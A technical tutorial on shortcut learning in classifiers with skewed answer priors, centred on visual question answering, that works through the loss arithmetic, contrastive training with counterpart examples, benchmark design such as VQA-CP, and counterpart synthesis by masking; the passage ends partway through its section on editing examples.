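# Contrastive training against look-alike examples to reduce shortcut reliance in classifiers with skewed answers

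## How skewed answers lead a classifier to a shortcut

A classifier is a program that picks one answer from a fixed list for each input, and it learns to do so from examples that people have labelled with the correct answer. Training data often contain a surface cue, a feature that is easy to detect and usually, but not always, appears with a particular answer. This skew means a model can score well by using a shortcut, which is a rule that answers from the cue alone. The shortcut works on new examples with the same skew but fails when the skew changes. Contrastive training against look-alikes is one family of remedies. It pairs a training example with a counterpart that has the same cue but a different correct answer, and rewards the model for telling the two apart.

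Most of the method was developed for visual question answering, where a model answers a question about a photograph. *VQA* (2015) established the usual form of the task with a dataset of 614,163 questions about 204,721 photographs. About 89% of the answers are a single word, so it is practical to treat the task as classification. The paper's models choose among the 1,000 most frequent answers, which cover 82.67% of the answers people gave.

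Many early experiments on shortcuts start from one of two base models, UpDn or LXMERT. *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering* (Anderson, He and colleagues, 2017) presented UpDn, which uses a detector to find objects in the image and weights them according to the question. UpDn won the 2017 VQA Challenge. In *LXMERT*, Tan and Bansal (2019) pretrained the second model, a transformer (the network design behind today's language models), on 9.18 million image-sentence pairs and then fine-tuned it to answer questions.

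A model can answer many questions about images from their wording alone. In *VQA*, a model given only the question scored 50.39%, while the best model with the image scored 57.75%. People who had to answer without the image scored only 40.81%. The question-only model probably beat them because it had learned which answers the dataset favours. The gap was wider on a later, more balanced version of the dataset, where LXMERT scored 72.5% and a language-only baseline scored 44.3%.

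### The arithmetic of a 90/10 skew

The answer prior is the distribution of correct answers among training examples that share a cue. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports some of the priors in the original VQA dataset. "Tennis" is the correct answer to 41% of the questions that start with "What sport is". Answering "yes" to every question that starts with "Do you see a" gives 87% accuracy.

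The running example is a made-up case of the same kind. In the training data, 90% of the "What color is the banana?" questions have the answer "yellow" and 10% have "green". The cue is the wording of the question, and the evidence that decides the answer is the colour of the banana in the picture.

For each input the model gives every answer $a$ on its list a number $s_a$, the score (also called a logit). The softmax function turns scores into probabilities:

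$$p_a = \frac{e^{s_a}}{\sum_b e^{s_b}}$$

Cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Suppose that the model ignores the image and scores "yellow" 2.2 higher than "green", with every other answer far below. The softmax then gives 0.9 and 0.1. The loss is 0.105 on a yellow banana and 2.303 on a green one, which averages to 0.325 over the training data. No model that is blind to the image can get a lower average. (UpDn rates each answer separately with a sigmoid function instead of a softmax, but a blind model settles on the same 0.9 and 0.1.)

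This blind model is right 90% of the time. A model that starts by giving equal probability to 1,000 answers has a loss of about 6.9. Learning the prior from the words alone removes about 95% of that loss, and only the remaining 0.325 depends on using the image of the banana.

The training pressure to look at the image also weakens once the model has learned the prior. Cross-entropy pushes the correct answer's score up and the others down in proportion to the error in the probabilities. When the model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.9 and "green" 0.1, each yellow banana pushes the "yellow" score up by 0.1 and each green banana pushes it down by 0.9. Over 100 examples these pushes cancel (90 × 0.1 against 10 × 0.9), so the part of the score that comes from the question stops changing. Training still strengthens a feature that tracks the banana's colour, because the direction of each push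 matches the colour, but the push on that feature averages 0.18 per example, compared with 0.5 at even odds between the two answers. Half of that 0.18 comes from the ten green bananas, so if the model finds some other way to get those ten right, there is very little pressure left to read the colour.

### Why training finds the cue first

This arithmetic doesn't show whether a model learns the prior or the banana's colour first. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that gradient descent learns the easy cue first in a simplified setting.

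Each input in their setting is a list of $d$ coordinates, all +1 or −1. The correct label depends on whether the first two coordinates agree or differ, which is the exclusive-or (XOR) function. Neither coordinate alone carries any information about the label, which makes the true signal harder to find. The third coordinate is the cue. It equals the label in a share $1-\lambda$ of the examples (the majority) and has the opposite sign in the remaining share $\lambda$ (the minority). The other coordinates are noise. The model is a two-layer network. Stochastic gradient descent trains both layers with binary cross-entropy, using fresh examples at every step.

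At first the weights on the cue and on the signal both grow geometrically, but the cue's initial push is larger by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$. The network soon predicts from the cue alone. The loss on majority examples is then small, which slows the cue's growth, and the large weight on the cue suppresses further growth of the signal. The theorem covers about as many steps as the network would need to learn XOR without the cue. By the end of those steps, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority and to 0 on the minority as $d$ grows.

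The full theorem needs an extreme skew: $\lambda$ must shrink faster than $1/\log d$, so that the minority vanishes as the inputs get larger. The banana prior, with its fixed minority of 10%, falls outside that condition. The first part of the proof, in which the cue takes the lead, does hold for a fixed minority. What happens afterwards is less certain. In simulations with a large enough minority, the cue's weight rose and then fell back, some neurons picked up the signal, and the network split into one part that used the signal and another that kept the cue. LaBonte and Muthukumar also give an idealised calculation for a single neuron, in which the signal grows at the rate

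$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

while the cue is in charge. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the factor $2\lambda(1-\lambda)$ is 0.18, the same weak pull as in the banana arithmetic, and the rate is about 0.40. With a minority of 1% the rate drops to about 0.09. So the result supports "cue first" for the banana question, and it suggests that a rarer exception makes for a much longer wait. It does not support "cue forever".

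The setting is also narrow in other ways: the network has two layers and no pretraining, the inputs are binary, and there is only one cue and one signal. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a model that already represents colour well before it sees its first question. Other theory supports the same conclusion, however. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that, under a linearised approximation of a network, the cue is learned faster early in training if it is strong and frequent enough. There is some tension between results on the later stages. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, found that on XOR-like data the preference for simple features grows stronger late in training, which is a reason not to rely on longer training to fix the problem.

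Real training also reuses a limited set of examples, so a model can rely on a shortcut and memorize the exceptions. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 features each. One feature determined the label perfectly. Another, the shortcut cue, was ten times larger in scale and agreed with the label 90% of the time. The model reached 100% accuracy on the training data, but less than 40% on test data where the cue agreed with the label only 10% of the time. It had used the cue to fit most of the training examples and accidental details of individual examples to fit the rest.

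The equivalent for bananas would be a model that answers "yellow" by default and identifies the few green ones by a memorised tablecloth or shadow. Its training loss would be close to zero even though it didn't use the banana's colour. Puli and colleagues attribute this behaviour to cross-entropy, which favours large margins (a margin is how far the correct answer's score leads). A model can reach a given margin with smaller weights by combining the cue and the noise than by using the perfect feature. They propose a loss that favours equal margins on all examples and needs no counterparts.

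### What a counterpart adds

Take a photograph of a yellow banana and one of a green banana, both with the question "What color is the banana?". Split the score of each answer into a part $c_a(q)$ that depends only on the question $q$ and a part $g_a(q,v)$ that depends on the image $v$ as well. The difference between the scores for the two images $v$ and $v'$ is

$$s_a(q,v) - s_a(q,v') = g_a(q,v) - g_a(q,v')$$

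This difference no longer includes the question-only part, so a loss that rewards the difference does not reward the model for knowing that bananas are usually yellow.

A cue-only model sees only the question, so it must give both images the same answer and, as Goyal and colleagues point out, get one of them wrong. On such pairs, a cue-only model that fits the 90/10 prior has an average cross-entropy loss of 1.20. The best any cue-only model can do is assign each answer a probability of 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.69, more than twice the 0.325 achievable on the skewed data.

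The answers have to be balanced for each question. Even if a dataset has as many "yes" answers as "no" answers overall, a classifier can still use a question's wording to predict the answer. In the original data, the answer is "yes" for 98% of questions that start with "Is there a clock" and "no" for 69% of those that start with "Is the man standing". Goyal and colleagues therefore looked for a second image for each question. For 22% of the questions, including the banana question, their annotators could not find one among the candidates. Counterparts are scarcest for the questions with the most skewed answers, which is a problem for the method.

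The model can also use other shortcuts to tell an image from its counterpart. If the green bananas hang in shops and the yellow ones lie in kitchens, it can tell them apart by the setting. The more closely the two images match in everything except the banana's colour, the fewer such shortcuts there are.

### The general form of a contrastive loss

Contrastive losses compare examples with one another. The anchor is the example that the model is training on, the positive is an example it should resemble, and the negatives are examples it should be told apart from. With the green banana as anchor, the positive could be another green banana with the same question, and the yellow banana, its counterpart, would be a negative. Let $z$, $z^+$ and $z^-_1,\dots,z^-_m$ be the vectors by which the model represents the anchor, the positive and the $m$ negatives. The common form, which Robinson, Sun and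 colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, analyse under the name InfoNCE, is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(z,z^+)/\tau}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(z,z^+)/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{\mathrm{sim}(z,z^-_i)/\tau}}$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ measures similarity, usually as the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The formula is cross-entropy again, but it uses similarities instead of answer scores, and the task is to identify the positive instead of answering the question. The loss falls as the anchor moves towards the positive and away from the negatives.

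The temperature $\tau$ sets how much the hardest negatives count. Suppose the anchor has a similarity of 0.7 to its counterpart and 0 to an unrelated picture of a bus. At a temperature of 1, the counterpart has about twice the bus picture's weight in the gradient. At 0.1, it has about 1,100 times the weight.

Robinson and colleagues proved that if the anchor, the positive and all the negatives share a feature, any encoder (the part of the model that produces the vectors) that minimises the loss discards that feature. The proof assumes independent, evenly distributed features and a number of negatives that goes to infinity, but the intuition is that a feature shared by every example cannot help to tell them apart. This matters for counterparts because when every example in the comparison carries the same question, the question's wording is a shared feature.

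This is the intended effect, but it has a drawback, because the model needs the wording to know that the question is about colour. In Robinson and colleagues' experiments with images that varied in colour, shape and texture, harder comparisons improved the model's representation of shape and texture but worsened its representation of colour. That seems a good reason to add a contrastive term to ordinary cross-entropy rather than replace cross-entropy with it.

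### More data, and contrastive pretraining

Collecting more examples in the ordinary way does not change the prior. With ten times as many banana questions at 90/10, the blind model is still right 90% of the time. More data may well help, but slowly, because many examples must be collected for each useful one. A larger number of green bananas is harder to memorise, and the theorem of Puli and colleagues applies only while the leftover group is small relative to the number of features. Teney, Abbasnedjad and van den Hengel (2020) write in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision* that more data from the same distribution cannot solve the problem, which seems a little too strong for the banana case, where the image determines the answer.

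Changing the composition of the training data helps more. Goyal and colleagues tested the winning model of the 2016 VQA Challenge on their balanced dataset. It scored 54.22% after training on the original data, 56.08% after training on a balanced set of similar size, and 59.14% after training on the full balanced set, which is about twice as large. These gains came with an ordinary loss. But ordinary training shuffles the examples and treats each one separately, so the model can't tell which examples form a pair. Teney and colleagues argue that this discards useful information about which changes in the input change the answer. A contrastive loss trains on the two examples as a pair. It can be combined with a separate correction for the answer prior, which adjusts for the skew itself. Both methods are usually tested on VQA-CP, a benchmark that re-splits the data so that the answer priors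 differ between training and test (*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, 2020).

Self-supervised contrastive pretraining uses nearly the same formula for another purpose. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, which trains without labels. The positive is a second, randomly altered version of the anchor image, and the negatives are everything else in the batch, up to 16,382 of them. The negatives need not share a cue with the anchor, and the training can produce shortcuts of its own. Chen and colleagues noticed that two crops of one photograph tend to have similar colours, so a network could match them by colour histogram alone. They countered this by distorting the colours at random, which is sensible for recognising objects but would encourage a model to overlook colour, which the banana question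 asks about.

*Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020) uses labels to choose the positives, which are all the examples in the batch that share the anchor's label. The negatives are still the rest of the batch. For a question about a green banana, they would mostly be examples with other questions, which the model can tell apart by their wording without using the image.

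## Setting up tests that show whether the shortcut is in use

Ordinary held-out accuracy can't show whether a model uses a shortcut. If 90% of the bananas in a dataset are yellow, a model that ignores the image and always answers "yellow" is right 90% of the time, and so is a model that reads the colour but misjudges one banana in ten. Several tests can tell these models apart, but they need data the model has never trained on, including some of the scarce green bananas, so it is best to set them up before training.

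### Tabulating the answer prior

The first test needs no model. For each cue, count how often each answer is correct in the training data. Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020), in *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?*, summarise such a table with the normalised entropy

$$\bar e = -\frac{1}{\log d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i \log p_i$$

where $d$ is the number of possible answers for the cue and $p_i$ is the share of answer $i$. The value is 1 when all answers are equally common and 0 when one answer is always correct. For the banana question it is 0.325/0.693, or about 0.47. (The numerator is the loss of the best blind model, so the table also gives the loss that a shortcut can reach.) Kervadec and colleagues treat a cue as imbalanced if the value is below 0.9. With two answers, that means the commoner one has a share above roughly 68%.

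The result depends on how finely one defines the cue. Answers to questions that start with "What color" may be spread fairly evenly overall, even though the word "banana" later in the question points strongly to "yellow", an example from *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (Si, Meng and colleagues, 2022). It therefore makes sense to tabulate answers by opening words, and again by opening words plus the main noun. However, very small groups, such as one with three examples, can look skewed by chance.

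### Training a cue-only model

A table covers only the cues that somebody thought of. Training a cue-only model can find others in the part of the input it is given. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the procedure, which is to cut every training and test example down to the chosen part of the input, train a new model from scratch on the reduced training set, and test it on the reduced test set. On VQA v2, the balanced version of the VQA dataset, always giving the most common training answer for the question's opening words scores 32.06%. A network trained on the whole question scores 43.01%, according to *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017), so the rest of the wording adds about 11 points.

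A test for the shortcut should use a model trained on the dataset's questions, because withholding the image from an existing model can miss most of the problem. *Reducing Text Bias in Synthetically Generated MCQAs for VLMs in Autonomous Driving* (Kulgod, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used four-way multiple-choice questions about what another road user does in a ten-second video clip. Gemini 2.5, a general-purpose model, had phrased the correct answers and written the wrong options. Without the video, the best off-the-shelf model scored 38.14%, about 13 points above chance. A small model fine-tuned on the questions with the video, then tested with the video blanked, scored 91.9%, or 66.9 points above chance, evidently because the style of the wrong options gave them away.

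To fix this, they took the wrong options from the correct answers to other clips, so that every option came from the same source. After fine-tuning on the new questions, the model's blind accuracy was 2.9 points above chance. This figure excludes questions with the option "agent not visible", which the model chose almost every time the video was blank. That is a reasonable answer to a blank video, so it gives no evidence about the wording. The model was also trained with the video. A model trained on the text alone, as in Feng and colleagues' procedure, would be a stricter check because it might learn cues that this one didn't need.

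When only a test set is available, it can be used for both training and scoring. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, divide the test set into five parts, train a text-only language model on four and score it on the fifth, repeating until every question has a score. On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning about videos, this raised the text-only model's score from 24.7 to 42.7. More than half of the benchmark's counting questions have the answer "2", which a model can learn only by seeing some of the answers. Before training, the model scored close to chance (25) on both VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions (25.5) and MMStar (24.2), a benchmark whose designers had selected questions that need the image. Training added 13.6 points on the VSI-Bench questions and 5.4 on MMStar.

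A high cue-only score shows that the cue predicts the answer, but not that a model with access to the whole input relies on it, as both *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) and *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) point out. Testing for that reliance requires changing the input or the prior and observing what the full model does.

A low score doesn't show that the data is free of shortcuts either. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this on SNLI, a dataset in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They hid a code word in each sentence so that only the two words together revealed the label. A model that sees both sentences can then solve the task without understanding either, but a model that sees only one can't use the code to beat chance. They also found a natural case, in which a model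 that saw only the second sentence scored 70.10%, and adding the last noun of the first sentence, which is useless to a person, raised this to 74.6%. In the banana example, the equivalent is a model that combines the question with the kitchen in the background, a shortcut that testing a question-only model would never reveal.

### Setting aside three sets of data

The in-domain test is a random sample held out from the training data. It shows how much a remedy lowers performance on data like the training data. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* recommends holding out 8,000 examples for VQA-CP.

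The shifted test has a different answer prior from the training data. For bananas, reversing the proportions to 10% yellow and 90% green would lower the blind model's accuracy from 90% to 10%, but would not change the accuracy of a model that reads the colour. Two common ways to build such a test are to re-split the whole dataset so that the training and test sets have different priors, and to leave the training data alone and test on the examples whose answers are rare for their cue.

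The third set is for model selection, which means choosing settings and when to stop training. It must be separate from the shifted test set, but researchers disagree on whether it should also be shifted. Kervadec and colleagues provide a shifted selection set. Si and colleagues argue that nobody knows the shift in advance in real use, so they select on in-domain data. The choice of selection data can reverse a result. They tested SSL, a method that uses an auxiliary task to balance the training data, on top of UpDn. On their shifted tests, SSL beat plain UpDn by about 0.25 points when they selected on shifted data, but was 1.18 points worse when they selected on in-domain data.

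Si and colleagues have the better argument when the aim is robustness to an unknown change. A shifted selection set is defensible if the developer knows what change to expect, for instance because the system will run in a shop that sells unripe bananas. In either case, anyone reporting a result should state which kind of selection set they used.

### Measuring paired accuracy

Paired accuracy is the share of counterpart pairs in which the model answers both members correctly. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) defines the same measure for sets of any size and calls it contrast consistency. VQA v2 contains ready-made image pairs, but Goyal and colleagues found that the two images had the same answer in about 9% of cases, and these pairs have to be removed.

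Suppose the in-domain test has 1,000 banana questions, 900 with yellow bananas and 100 with green ones. Pairing each green banana with a different yellow one gives 100 pairs. The table compares three imaginary models.

| Model | Accuracy on all 1,000 questions | Accuracy on the 200 paired questions | Paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "yellow" | 90.0% | 50% | 0% |
| Answers "yellow" except for 4 green bananas it recognises | 90.4% | 52% | 4% |
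| Reads the colour and is right 90% of the time for both colours | 90.0% | 90% | about 81% |

The last figure is 0.9 × 0.9, which assumes that the model's errors on the two members of a pair are independent. In-domain accuracy is similar for all three models and highest for the second, but the third model's paired accuracy is 77 points higher than the second's.

The first and last columns can differ this much because the full test is skewed, while the pairs are balanced. Within the pairs, accuracy on single questions and paired accuracy constrain each other, and Johnson and Marasović (2023) derive the limits in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*. If a model answers $a$ of the $2n$ questions in $n$ pairs correctly, the number of pairs it gets fully right lies between $\max(0, a-n)$ and $\lfloor a/2 \rfloor$. At 50% accuracy on single questions, paired accuracy can be anything from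 0 to 50%. At 90%, it must be between 80% and 90%.

Paired accuracy can also be compared with chance. Flipping a coin between "yellow" and "green" gets both members of a pair right 25% of the time. A blind model gets no pairs right, so a paired accuracy well below chance is a strong sign of a shortcut. Johnson and Marasović turn this comparison into a measure called relative consistency. It is the probability that paired accuracy would be the same or lower if the model's correct answers were scattered at random over the pairs.

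They recalculated some published results in this way. A grammatical parser with 55.3% accuracy had a paired accuracy of 17.3%, and a reading-comprehension model with 40.1% accuracy had a similar paired accuracy of 17.6%. If errors were independent, paired accuracy would be about 31% for the parser and 16% for the reading model. The relative consistency was close to zero for the parser and 97.8% for the reading model. The calculation treats all questions as equally difficult, which they never are, so it is better for comparing models on the same pairs than for judging a model in absolute terms.

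### How VQA-CP changes the prior

Agrawal and colleagues built the shifted test VQA-CP ("VQA under Changing Priors") from the training and validation questions of existing datasets. Version 1 uses the original VQA data and version 2 uses VQA v2.

Each question has one of 65 types, determined by its first few words. Agrawal and colleagues grouped the questions that share both a type and a correct answer, then assigned whole groups to training or test. "What color is the dog?" with the answer "white" is in the same group as "What color is the plate?" with the answer "white", but not in the same group as "What color is the dog?" with the answer "black". The procedure adds one group to the test set, then adds to the training set the remaining group that covers the most words still missing from training, and repeats this until the test set holds about a third of the data. Matching the words keeps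 the test from depending on unfamiliar vocabulary. Version 2 has about 438,000 training questions and 220,000 test questions, and 99% of the content words in the test questions also occur in training.

Because each group stays whole, an answer that is common for a question type in training is rare for that type in the test, and vice versa. In version 1, "tennis" is the most frequent training answer to "What sport" questions, and "skiing" is the most frequent test answer. Always giving the most common training answer for the question type scores 32.06% on VQA v2 and 8.76% on VQA-CP v2. The second score would be zero if the people who supplied the answers had always agreed. The winner of the 2016 VQA Challenge fell from 59.71% to 36.33% between the same two datasets.

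This design penalises the shortcut heavily, but it is predictable. Anyone who knows how the split works can gain points without looking at the image by avoiding the common training answer.

### How methods came to exploit the benchmark

*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) presents VQA-CP as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It criticises three practices. Most methods relied on knowing how the split was built, either by using the 65 question types directly or by pushing answers away from the training prior. Most researchers also selected their models on the test set, since VQA-CP has no official validation set. And they usually measured in-domain accuracy after retraining on VQA v2, where the answers are more balanced, so the in-domain and shifted accuracies came from two different models.

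To show how much these practices can inflate a score, the paper tests several methods that have no practical use. The simplest guesses at random from the training prior for the question's type. A variant inverts that prior, choosing each answer with probability inversely proportional to its training frequency. Another trains UpDn normally, then discards its top answer at test time. The last adds a penalty during training. The table gives accuracy on VQA-CP v2 in per cent. "Other" questions have answers that are neither yes or no nor a number.

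| Method | In-domain, all | Shifted, all | Shifted, yes/no | Shifted, number | Shifted, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn, ordinary training | 64.73 | 38.82 | 42.98 | 12.18 | 43.95 |
| Random guess, training prior | 37.62 | 10.44 | 25.87 | 9.27 | 2.57 |
| Random guess, inverted prior | 24.35 | 31.81 | 83.25 | 49.30 | 0.02 |
| UpDn, top answer struck out | 30.90 | 40.61 | 82.44 | 27.63 | 22.26 |
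| UpDn, random-image penalty, λ = 5 | 59.28 | 51.15 | 75.06 | 24.30 | 45.99 |
| UpDn, random-image penalty, λ = 12 | 54.24 | 55.37 | 83.89 | 41.60 | 44.20 |

Random guessing from the inverted prior beat every published method in the paper's comparison on yes/no and number questions, where the best of those methods had reached 72.78% and 31.12%, respectively. On "other" questions, where there are over a thousand plausible answers, the same guessing scored close to zero.

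The random-image penalty deserves a closer look because it resembles serious methods. For each question $q_i$ with image $v_i$ and correct answer $a_i$, training also pairs the question with an image $\tilde v_i$ drawn at random from the same batch. The loss is

$$L = \sum_i \mathrm{CE}(q_i, v_i, a_i) + \lambda \sum_i p_{a_i}(q_i, \tilde v_i)$$

The first term is UpDn's ordinary cross-entropy, and the second is the softmax probability that the model assigns to the correct answer when given the wrong image. The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty.

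The penalty lowers a model's confidence about the banana when the picture shows a bus, which sounds reasonable, but it also pushes the model towards the rarer answer. Over the 90/10 banana questions, its average value is $0.9\,p_{\text{yellow}} + 0.1\,p_{\text{green}}$. If the model divides its probability between those two answers, the penalty is lowest at $p_{\text{green}} = 1$ rather than at even odds. Without evidence from the image, the penalty therefore favours the reverse of the training prior, which is what VQA-CP rewards.

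The results fit this account. At $\lambda = 12$, the penalty raised accuracy on the shifted test set from 38.82% to 55.37%, above the best published figure in the comparison, 52.01%. Accuracy rose 41 points on yes/no questions and 29 on number questions, but only a quarter of a point on "other" questions. In-domain accuracy fell by 10.5 points. The usual practice of retraining on VQA v2 to measure in-domain accuracy would have hidden most of that loss, since the retrained model with the penalty reached 57.24%, only 2.7 points below UpDn without it.

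### Rules for reading a shifted result

These experiments suggest that the most important rule for judging whether a method reduces shortcut reliance is to evaluate the same trained model, with the same settings, on both the in-domain and the shifted test. If the model gains on one test but loses as much on the other, it may only have exchanged one prior for another.

Evaluators should also break results down by answer type and look at the "other" questions first, because an overall score mixes them with yes/no questions, on which a model can do well by inverting the prior. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* explains that a simple classifier can identify the answer type of more than 99% of questions, so one could tune a method on "other" questions and invert the prior for the rest.

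"Other" questions are harder to game, but the in-domain test is still needed. When models were trained and tested on these questions alone, the random-image penalty at its best setting ($\lambda = 4$) raised shifted accuracy from 45.96% to 47.95% and lowered in-domain accuracy from 59.14% to 56.89%. At $\lambda = 2$, the gain was 1.89 points and the loss 1.62. The paper interprets such results as a sign of some real improvement in generalisation, but the in-domain losses look roughly as large as the gains.

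Detecting small differences requires several training runs with different random seeds. In Kervadec and colleagues' experiments, UpDn's accuracy on rare answers had a standard deviation of 0.9 points across at least four runs, so a one-point gain from a single run is weak evidence. The baseline also needs as much tuning as the new method. If the method adds a term to the loss, the size of the effect should vary with the term's weight.

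### Gains that survive irrelevant cues

A method can produce a real gain for a different reason than the intended one. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) examined two methods, HINT and SCR, that train a model to be sensitive to the image regions people consider relevant. HINT uses maps of where people looked, and SCR can use people's written explanations. Both had improved UpDn by 8 to 10 points on VQA-CP v2, and the obvious explanation was that the model now used the relevant regions.

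Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with the wrong regions. In one version they inverted the importance scores, so the model learned to attend to what people had ignored. In another they assigned fixed random scores, and in a third they drew new random scores on every pass through the data. They averaged the results over five runs.

Plain UpDn scored 40.1% on the shifted test. HINT scored 48.2% with the relevant regions, 48.0% with the irrelevant ones and 48.1% with either kind of random score. SCR scored 49.1% with the relevant regions and 49.1% to 49.2% with the others. Statistical tests showed no significant difference among the versions of each method. That alone would not prove them equivalent, but each altered version was also right or wrong on the same questions as the normal version about 90% of the time.

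The methods seem to work by making the model fit its training data less well. Training accuracy fell from 84.0% to 73.9% with HINT and to 75.9% with SCR, and on VQA v2, where the prior does not change, both lowered validation accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%. To test this explanation, Shrestha and colleagues added a loss term that uses no information about the image and pushes the scores of all answers, correct or not, towards zero. With this term applied to a fixed 1% of the training data, the model scored 48.9% on the shifted test, about the same as with the elaborate methods.

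They recommend reporting training accuracy along with test accuracy, since a model that had learned to use the image should not have to do worse on its training data. Their experiment also provides a pattern for testing contrastive training. One model is trained with the proper counterparts and another with the counterparts shuffled among the questions, with everything else kept the same. If the shuffled version gains as much, the pairing did not cause the improvement.

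### Testing for other cues

VQA-CP shifts only the relation between a question's opening words and its answer, so a model could score well on it and still answer "tennis" whenever it detects a racket. Three other benchmarks cover more of the possible cues. They don't deliberately invert the prior, and they keep the natural skew of the training data.

GQA-OOD, by Kervadec and colleagues, tests models on rare answers within narrow groups of questions. The questions come from GQA, a dataset of automatically generated questions about real photographs, and are grouped by the objects they mention as well as their form. In each imbalanced group, an answer counts as rare if it occurs no more than 1.2 times as often as the average answer. If a group about banana color has 90 "yellow" answers and 10 "green" ones, the average is 50, so the limit is 60 and only "green" is rare. The benchmark reports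 the same trained model's accuracy on rare and common answers separately.

UpDn scored 42.1% on rare answers and 49.1% on common ones. Three methods designed for VQA-CP (RUBi, BP and LM) all lowered accuracy on rare answers, to between 30.8% and 35.7%. LM had the highest VQA-CP score of the models compared, 52.0%, but scored only 32.2% on rare answers here. Kervadec and colleagues also tried a model that received a correct list of the objects in each image instead of detecting them, and its accuracy hardly depended on how rare the answer was. That suggests some reliance on the prior comes from poor vision, because a model that can't recognize an object can do little but guess.

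VQA-CE tests for shortcuts that combine question words with objects in the image. In *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021) ran an object detector on the images of VQA v2 and searched the training set for combinations of question words and detected objects that predict a particular answer. They kept rules that were right at least 30% of the time and found about 1.12 million, some 90% of which involve both words and objects. One rule answers "tennis" when the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket. It is right for 98% of the 667 training examples it covers. The benchmark consists of the 63,298 validation questions for which every applicable rule gives a wrong answer, such as a question about the sport played on a field behind someone with a racket. Researchers can test any model trained on VQA v2 without retraining it.

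UpDn scored 63.52% on the full validation set and 33.91% on these counterexamples. Some of that drop may have other causes than shortcuts, because questions on which every rule fails are probably harder in other ways. Comparisons between methods are more informative. Of seven methods tested on VQA-CP, none improved on UpDn by more than 0.5 points on the counterexamples. The largest gain came from the random-image penalty, which had added over 15 points on VQA-CP in the same comparison. Another method gained 0.45 points but lost 10 on the full validation set.

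VQA-VS covers nine cues. Si and colleagues label each question with its type, its most telling keyword, the most telling object in the image, and various combinations of these. They find the keyword by comparing how often each word appears with the correct answer to how often it would by chance. For each cue, they put the examples with rare answers into a shifted test, using the same 1.2 limit as GQA-OOD. They also provide an in-domain selection set and an in-domain test of 164,264 questions, so all the figures come from a single trained model.

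Testing each shortcut separately can show that a method reduces reliance on some shortcuts but increases it on others. LMH, which trains the main model together with a model of the answer prior, raised UpDn's accuracy from 41.57% to 52.01% on VQA-CP v2. On VQA-VS, it gained 0.9 points on the test for question type and less on the tests for objects and pairs of objects, but scored lower than plain UpDn on the other six. It averaged 45.85% across the nine tests, compared with 46.80% for plain UpDn, and its in-domain accuracy was 8.3 points lower. LXMERT, which had no correction for shortcuts but far more pretraining, averaged 53.70% and beat UpDn on all nine tests and in-domain.

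## Making counterparts by editing an example

When people can't find a counterpart among existing photographs, as happened with the banana question, they can make one by editing. They can start with a picture of a yellow banana and the question "What color is the banana?", then change the picture or the question until "yellow" is no longer correct. The possible edits differ in how much work they take and in how informative the new label is.

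| Edit | Result | New label |
|---|---|---|
| Mask the banana | The same kitchen with the banana missing | not "yellow" |
| Mask the word "banana" | The same picture with an incomplete question | not "yellow" |
| Erase the banana and fill the gap | A kitchen without a banana | "no", if the question was "Is there a banana?" |
| Invert the banana's colours | A blue banana | "blue" |
| Repaint the banana with a generative model | A green banana | "green" |

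### Masking objects and words

The cheapest edit is masking. In 2020, Chen, Yan and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing for Robust Visual Question Answering*, introduced CSS, which makes a masked copy of each example while the model trains and needs no extra human labels. UpDn receives an image as a list of detected objects, each described by a vector, so CSS can mask an object by dropping its vector from the list. It works in four steps:

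1. **Shortlist the objects.** A language tool picks out the nouns in the question and the answer. CSS keeps a fixed number of objects whose category names are closest in meaning to those nouns.
2. **Score each object.** The score is the gradient of the correct answer's probability with respect to the object's vector $v_i$, summed over the vector's components: $s_i = \mathbf{1}^\top \nabla_{v_i} P(a)$. A high score means that strengthening the object's features would make the model more confident in the correct answer.
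3. **Mask the top objects.** A softmax turns the scores into shares. CSS masks the smallest set of top-scoring objects whose combined share exceeds 0.65.
4. **Assign a new label.** The model answers the question from the masked-out objects alone. The more confident it is in the original answer, the less that answer should apply to the copy without them.

Suppose the shortlist contains the banana with a score of 2.0, a bowl with 1.0 and a table with 0.1. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, so the shares are 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The banana passes the threshold on its own, so CSS masks nothing else. If the bowl scored 1.1 instead of 1.0, the banana's share would drop to 0.64, below the threshold, and CSS would mask the bowl as well.

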